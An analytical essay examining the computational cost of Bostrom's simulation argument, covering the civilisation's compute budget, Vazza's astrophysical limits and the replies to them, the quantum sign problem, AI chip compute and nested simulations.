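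A civilisation's total computing power matters more than the speed of one machine. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) estimates this total at 10^85 operations, supposing that a civilisation spreads to other stars and surrounds them with structures that collect their energy to power computers. A commenter on *Nick Bostrom: how big is the cosmic endowment*, an online post of the passage, describes the figure as a conservative lower bound. That many operations would be enough for about 10^48 ancestor-simulations at the high estimate in the 2003 paper, and for about 10^14 even if simulating each brain took the physical maximum number of operations. A full-fidelity simulation of the universe would take all the operations of 10^35 such civilisations.

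### The budget argument

Bostrom's FAQ adds an argument that works even if full-fidelity simulations are possible. Bostrom argues that if the simulators live in a base universe whose physics allows much more powerful computers than ours does, we would still be unlikely to live in a full-fidelity simulation, because the same computing power could run a vastly larger number of simplified ones. Dividing the 10^120 operations needed for one full-fidelity universe by his corrected estimate for one observer-limited history of humankind gives roughly 10^83 to 10^86 such histories.

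A full-fidelity universe might contain many civilisations. Suppose a history like ours took place around each of 10^24 stars, a generous count for the observable universe. For the same computation, simplified histories would still outnumber these by at least 10^59 to one. Most simulated people would live in full-fidelity universes only if the simulators used less than about one part in 10^59 of their computing power for simplified histories.

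This reasoning assumes that the simulators want populated histories and will use the computation they save by simplifying them to run as many more as they can. A historian might want that, but a cosmologist studying how galaxies form would need to simulate the galaxies, and might create people only as a by-product. The simulators might also lose interest. If they stopped after a million simplified histories, a single full-fidelity universe with 10^24 inhabited planets would contain most of the simulated people.

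Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard argue that simulators who wanted tourism or games could choose whatever laws of physics took the least computation, and those would probably not include quantum mechanics. They think our physics does not look chosen to save computation, since it allows 1.4 kilograms of matter to compute about 10^34 times as fast as a brain does. Simulators with more serious purposes would prefer societies and environments like their own, because they could apply the lessons more easily. An ancestor-simulation is of this second type, so its physics would seem to its inhabitants to need a lot of computation, even if the computer seldom calculated it in full. Like Bostrom, Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard conclude that the most useful simulation would vary its level of detail and compute less whenever nobody was paying close attention.

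Even if simulations that need less computation are more numerous, it doesn't follow that we should expect to be in the kind that needs the least, with only one conscious inhabitant. Bostrom calls these "me-simulations". Everyone else in them would be a shadow-person, simulated just well enough to seem real. He points out that there would have to be about 100 billion times as many me-simulations as ancestor-simulations before most simulated people lived in them. A limit on computation gives no reason to expect this. Simulating one life takes about a hundred-billionth of the computation of simulating 100 billion lives, so with the same computation, me-simulations would produce at best as many conscious people as ancestor-simulations. They would probably produce fewer, because each one needs its own surroundings and shadow-people. The limit is a reason to expect simulations that use little computation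 per conscious mind, however many minds each one contains.

### The missing cost of the surroundings

Bostrom's calculation covers only brains. He argues that sensory experience adds a negligible amount, because human senses take in at most about 10^8 bits per second, a millionth of his lowest estimate of the brain's operations per second. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard object that this counts the sensory bits but ignores the computation needed to find them. By the same logic, they say, solving chess would be easy, because there are only three possible results (White wins, Black wins or a draw). The computer has to find bits that keep everyone's experiences consistent with one another and with the known laws of physics.

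They are right that a small output can require an enormous computation, but they haven't shown that computing what observers perceive requires one. A chess program that only had to convince people who couldn't check its answer could give any answer. Bostrom's simulators are in a similar position wherever the inhabitants can't check what they see. The astronomer David Kipping, in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument* (2020), suggests that physical arguments cannot convincingly refute the simulation argument, because a convincing simulation may not need quantum-level detail. The strength of this reply depends on how likely it is that such detail can be left out.

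The estimate also excludes the operations that the simulators' own software would need to read everyone's beliefs, anticipate what they will look at and invent details. If this took a thousand times as much computation as the brains, an ancestor-simulation would need about 10^40 operations, and the planet-sized computer would still finish in 15 milliseconds.

With 10^85 operations, a civilisation could run a million histories even if simulating the surroundings took 10^41 times as much computation as simulating the minds. That much computation per history would be more than enough to simulate the Earth without Bostrom's shortcuts. At 10^40 operations per second per kilogram, simulating all the ordinary matter of the Earth for 100,000 years takes about 2 × 10^77 operations. If the civilisation's computers could perform quantum operations with no overhead, 10^85 of them would be enough for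 about fifty million such histories.

The simulation argument, however, depends on civilisations running huge numbers of simulations with only a minute fraction of their resources. A civilisation that used a billionth of its 10^85 operations for ancestor-simulations could not complete even one that included the whole Earth in atomic detail. If it computed only the minds, it could run more than 10^38 simulations. Bostrom's reply therefore works only if simulators leave most of the Earth, as well as most of the universe, uncomputed most of the time.

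## Cases in which unobserved detail may still have to be computed

Bostrom's reply makes one exception, for devices that turn unobserved microscopic events into results people can check. In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, the astrophysicist Vazza (2025) in effect extends this exception to the whole Earth. He calculates what three simulations would require and finds that even the least detailed would be far too slow to be practical.

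### Three simulations and a black hole

The calculation starts from the most information that a region can hold. According to the holographic principle, an idea from the physics of black holes, this maximum grows with the area of the region's boundary and not with its volume. For a body of energy E and radius R, it is

I = 2πER / (ħc ln 2) bits.

Storing a bit takes energy because the computer must first erase whatever its memory held. Erasing one bit at temperature T releases at least k_B T ln 2 of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. Vazza sets T at 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of the microwave radiation that fills space, and multiplies this minimum by the number of bits to get the energy needed just to load the simulation.

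| Simulation | Smallest detail (metres) | Bits | Energy to load (joules) | Computing time per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible universe | 1.6 × 10^−35 | 3.5 × 10^124 | 8.9 × 10^101 | none given |
| Earth, full resolution | 1.6 × 10^−35 | 9.8 × 10^74 | 2.6 × 10^52 | none given |
| Earth, low resolution | 1.2 × 10^−23 | 1.65 × 10^51 | 4.3 × 10^28 | 1.3 to 100 million years |

Loading the first simulation would take more energy than the visible universe contains, which is about 2.7 × 10^71 joules, so nobody in a universe like ours could do it. Loading the second would take roughly the energy in the mass of a star cluster, and each time step would take about as much again. The third needs only the energy the Sun gives off in two minutes, which Vazza accepts an advanced civilisation might have.

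Vazza bases the resolution of the third simulation on particle physics. He assumes that a simulation can't be coarser than the shortest wavelength that experiments reveal, and particles with more energy have shorter wavelengths. The Large Hadron Collider probes about 10^−18 metres, but only inside a 27-kilometre ring. The most energetic cosmic rays probe about 10^−26 metres, but only in the last hundred kilometres of air. If these were the only constraints, the rest of the planet could be simulated much more coarsely, since seismologists have mapped its deep interior only at a resolution of about a hundred kilometres. But Vazza argues that neutrinos require fine detail throughout the Earth, because they hardly interact with matter and so pass right through it. Physicists have detected a neutrino with an energy of about 10^17 electronvolts, and he applies its wavelength, 1.2 × 10^−23 metres,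 to the entire planet.

Vazza chooses a black hole as the computer, following Lloyd's work on the most powerful computers that physics allows. A black hole big enough to store the third simulation would have a mass of about 9 × 10^17 kilograms, similar to that of a large asteroid, and a radius of about a nanometre. It would perform between 8 × 10^15 and 5.6 × 10^17 operations per second on each bit, depending on its temperature. But this is too slow, because the simulation has to advance in steps of 4.1 × 10^−32 seconds, the time light takes to cross its smallest detail, and one simulated second contains 2.4 × 10^31 steps. At one operation per bit per step, the black hole would need at least 4.2 × 10^13 seconds, or 1.3 million years, to compute one simulated second (the paper gives 14 million years because of a conversion error). At the lower temperature, it would need about 100 million years.

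A longer time step makes the simulation much faster. With steps of 10^−20 seconds, about the shortest interval anyone has measured in a laboratory, Vazza finds that each simulated second takes between 40 and 10,000 seconds to compute. He still rules this version out, because at the upper end the tiny black hole would need as much power as a bright quasar.

### Detectors and slow clocks

The third simulation is called "low resolution", but it would need 4 × 10^82 operations for each simulated second (its bits multiplied by its steps). By the Margolus–Levitin theorem, the Earth could perform at most about 3 × 10^75 operations per second, even if all its mass were available as energy. The simulation would therefore do about ten million times as much computing as the Earth could, because it updates every bit at every step, even where no neutrino is passing.

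A neutrino telescope records flashes of light near its own sensors, and nobody observes the rest of the neutrino's path through the planet, so a simulator would have no reason to compute it. The simulator could wait until a detection was due, pick an energy and a direction that fitted earlier results, and compute a track only around the detector. Vazza allows this kind of local detail for the collider and for cosmic rays. In a footnote he also allows the simulator to use "a modest amount of extra computing resources" to fake data for astrophysicists and cosmologists. High-energy neutrinos from other galaxies are astronomical data too, and he doesn't explain why a simulator who can fake a telescope image couldn't fake these.

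The computer's speed also shouldn't be judged against real time, because people in a simulation can't tell how long the computer takes over each of their seconds. Their brains and clocks run at the same pace as everything around them. At Vazza's speeds, 100,000 years of history would take 10^26 to 10^28 seconds, well within the 10^35 seconds or more that he estimates the black hole would last before it evaporated.

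The total number of operations matters much more for Bostrom's argument, and the third simulation would need far too many. A history of 100,000 years would take about 10^95 operations, but the 10^85 that Bostrom estimates for a civilisation spread across many stars would cover only about four minutes. If each step erased every bit, one simulated second would also use about four times the energy in the mass of the Milky Way. Cannon (2025), in *Vazza Overstates Constraints on the Simulation*, replies that reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, might greatly reduce the energy needed for error correction. It would not reduce the number of operations. If a simulation had to model the whole planet at neutrino resolution all the time, N_I would be zero.

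### Keeping the story straight

Vazza gives a reason why local detail might not be enough. He accepts that physics can't rule out a simulation of a single mind that hallucinates everything else. But giving many minds a "shared and consistent experience of reality" requires a consistent model of the world. He thinks that once people do physical experiments, this model soon grows to cover the whole Earth down to very small scales. The only exception he mentions is a simulation in which all scientists lack consciousness and report made-up measurements.

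Edge and Brown (2026) answered with a commentary of the same title in the same journal. In the essay announcing it, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, they object that Vazza asserts this growth without arguing for it. They think people can share a consistent world if each thing behaves properly when somebody examines it. In his FAQ, Bostrom makes a similar point about an earlier proposal by the physicists Beane, Davoudi and Savage to look for traces of a computational grid in the arrival directions of cosmic rays. He calls a uniform grid across the observable universe "wildly computationally profligate" when crude models of people's immediate surroundings would do.

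Vazza (2026) responded on Mastodon on 22 April 2026 and stood by the paper. He wrote that he had tested the versions of the hypothesis that physics can test, and had found no way to test a solipsistic version or one run from an entirely different universe. That is a fair account of the paper's scope, but Bostrom's proposal is neither of these versions. It has billions of conscious inhabitants, and the simulators may live under physics like ours. The two sides disagree about whether consistency among those inhabitants requires a detailed Earth, and Vazza doesn't address this in the post.

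Edge and Brown are right that Vazza offers no calculation for this step, but they offer no method either. In a comment on Aaronson's 2024 blog post on the subject, someone signing as Sabine asked how a program could answer everyone's questions consistently without simulating everything, and suggested that anyone who knew should tell climate scientists. Another reply, a 2026 preprint that reuses the main part of Vazza's title and adds *from a Biological Point of View*, proposes a simulation modelled on the immune system that computes things only when events require it, but explicitly stops short of giving a design.

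The simulators must store whatever people have seen, because any detail added later has to fit it. If a geologist photographs the crystals in a rock, and somebody examines the same rock with a better microscope fifty years later, the new detail has to match the old photograph. Bostrom's figures of 10^8 bits per second for the senses and 1.5 × 10^20 seconds of human life imply that everything anyone has ever sensed comes to about 10^28 bits. That is 10^23 times fewer than Vazza's low-resolution Earth, so memory is not the difficult part of the problem.

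Inventing new details that fit the old ones is harder, but how hard depends on what people can check. A simulator only has to produce weather that nobody can show to be wrong, whereas climate scientists have to predict the real atmosphere. Nobody knows the winds in enough detail to prove that next month's storm should have gone elsewhere. Earthquakes are harder to simulate convincingly, because stations all over the world record the same waves and their readings have to be consistent with the same planetary interior. Even so, at the hundred-kilometre resolution that seismologists have reached, the Earth divides into only about a million blocks.

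A simulator cannot simply invent a result when people know both the starting conditions and the rule, and can verify the outcome. It then has to produce the one right answer, which it may only be able to find by carrying out the computation. This can happen with both quantum experiments and computers.

### Quantum systems

*Quantized gravitational responses and the sign problem* (Ringel and Kovrizhin, 2017) does not discuss the simulation hypothesis, although news reports that year described it as proof that we don't live in a simulation. The paper is about quantum Monte Carlo, a way of studying quantum systems on ordinary computers. The method translates a quantum system into a collection of classical arrangements, gives each one a weight, and samples them at random in proportion to their weights. This works if the weights are positive or zero, like probabilities. For many systems, some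 weights are negative or complex and the sampling breaks down, a difficulty physicists call the sign problem.

A change of variables sometimes removes the problem, but Ringel and Kovrizhin argue that for certain materials no local change of variables can, meaning one that mixes only neighbouring parts of the system. Their main example is a version of the fractional quantum Hall effect, which occurs in thin layers in a strong magnetic field. If all the weights were positive or zero, every disturbance at the edge of such a layer would have a mirror-image partner travelling the opposite way along the same edge. These disturbances travel in only one direction, so the weights can't all be positive or zero.

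This result rules out one family of methods for one class of materials. Aaronson, in *Because you asked* (2017), lists four separate gaps between it and the headlines:

- Other classical methods might work where this one fails.
- Nobody has proved that classical computers can't simulate quantum ones efficiently, although most computer scientists believe it.
- The simulators could use a quantum computer.
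- They could use a classical one and take a trillion years over each of our seconds.

The last answer is weaker here than the others, because simulators under our physics can perform only a limited number of operations. If each additional qubit doubles the work, a classical computer passes 10^120 operations at about 400 qubits. The third answer is enough by itself, and Bostrom gives it too. He adds that simulators needn't compute the physics faithfully if they can produce convincing appearances, if necessary by altering instrument readings and data files.

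A result is hard for a simulator to fake if it is hard to find but easy to check. Suppose people use a quantum computer to factor a number far too large for any classical machine to factor. Anybody can check the factors by multiplying them. A simulator who can't find the factors has to tamper with every such check, or with the memory of everyone who makes one. In a comment under his post, Aaronson describes a world simulated on classical computers that handles quantum mechanics only approximately and when needed. He suggests that one could see testing this idea, and presumably refuting it, as a main scientific reason to build large quantum computers. Success would be evidence against purely classical simulators, but not against simulators with quantum computers, who would need roughly as many qubits to simulate our machine as it contains.

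### Computers inside the simulation

Ordinary computers raise the same issue on a much larger scale. People run the same program on different machines and compare the results, and a single wrong step can make the final answer wrong. The simulators could skip calculations whose results nobody uses. For the other calculations, they would have to perform about as many operations as the simulated machines appear to, unless they found a faster method.

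For now this adds little. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the AI chips installed at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 16 million Nvidia H100s. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 arithmetic operations per second at its peak, so together they would perform about 1.6 × 10^22. At Bostrom's rates, the brains of the eight billion people now alive perform between 10^24 and 10^27 operations per second. The chips would therefore add between about 0.002 and 2 per cent to the computation needed for the brains. This leaves out phones and laptops, but ten billion of them at 10^12 operations per second each would add only another 10^22.

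The proportion is changing quickly, since the stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling every year, it would pass the low estimate for all living brains in 2029 and the high one around the start of 2036, though Epoch AI warns that spending may not keep growing this fast after 2026. AI chips add little to the computation needed to simulate history up to the present. Even running constantly at full speed, all those built so far would have performed only about 10^30 operations, less than a thousandth of the lowest estimate for the minds in one ancestor-simulation.

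The simulation would need far more computation later if the simulated civilisation became posthuman. If simulated people built Bostrom's planet-sized computer and checked its results, simulating one second of its operation could take as much computation as simulating every human mind in history nearly 70,000 times.

### Simulations inside simulations

Simulated people with such a computer might run ancestor-simulations of their own, whose inhabitants might do the same. This can't increase the total computation. Apart from shortcuts such as reusing stored results, every operation at an inner level takes at least one operation on the base universe's computer. If that computer performs 10^60 operations and half of them go towards an inner simulation, the inner simulation has at most 5 × 10^59, and the total is still 10^60. If each level passes on at most half of what it receives, the tenth level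 down gets less than a thousandth of the total.

Most computation happens in the base universe, but this doesn't mean that we are probably in it, because most observers could still be simulated. Nearly all the operations in an unsimulated universe take place in stars, gas and rock, while an observer-limited simulation uses most of its operations for minds. A civilisation could run 10^38 or more ancestor-simulations with a billionth of its 10^85 operations, which is only about one part in 10^44 of the 10^120 operations that Lloyd allows the universe. The simulations' inhabitants would still outnumber the civilisation's own unsimulated ancestors by more than 10^38 to one.

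Nesting simulations doesn't increase the number of people that a fixed number of operations can produce, because a mind three levels down takes at least as many operations on the base computer as a mind one level down. Aaronson thinks a proper version of the argument would begin with a probability for each place we might occupy in the chain of simulations. He says he doesn't have these probabilities, partly because of the infinities involved.

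Nesting makes each simulation need more computing power as its inhabitants advance, and some critics think this growth defeats the argument. Bostrom answers that the simulators could stop a simulated civilisation from using too much computing power, or end its world soon after it started using too much, which need not mean ending the people in it. Unless the base universe allows infinite computation, most civilisations might then be what he calls "leaf nodes", which are simulated but never run real simulations themselves.

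Bostrom's formula can give the wrong answer if its averages include leaf nodes, the simulated civilisations that run no simulations of their own. Suppose one unsimulated civilisation runs a million ancestor-simulations, and none of the simulated civilisations runs any. Averaged over all 1,000,001 civilisations, each runs just under one simulation, which the formula converts to an f_sim of 0.5, although the true figure is 0.999999. f_p and N therefore have to describe unsimulated civilisations only, so simulated worlds that end early are not evidence for Bostrom's first alternative, that almost no civilisations reach the posthuman stage. The people living in those worlds would still have much the same prospects as if that alternative were true.
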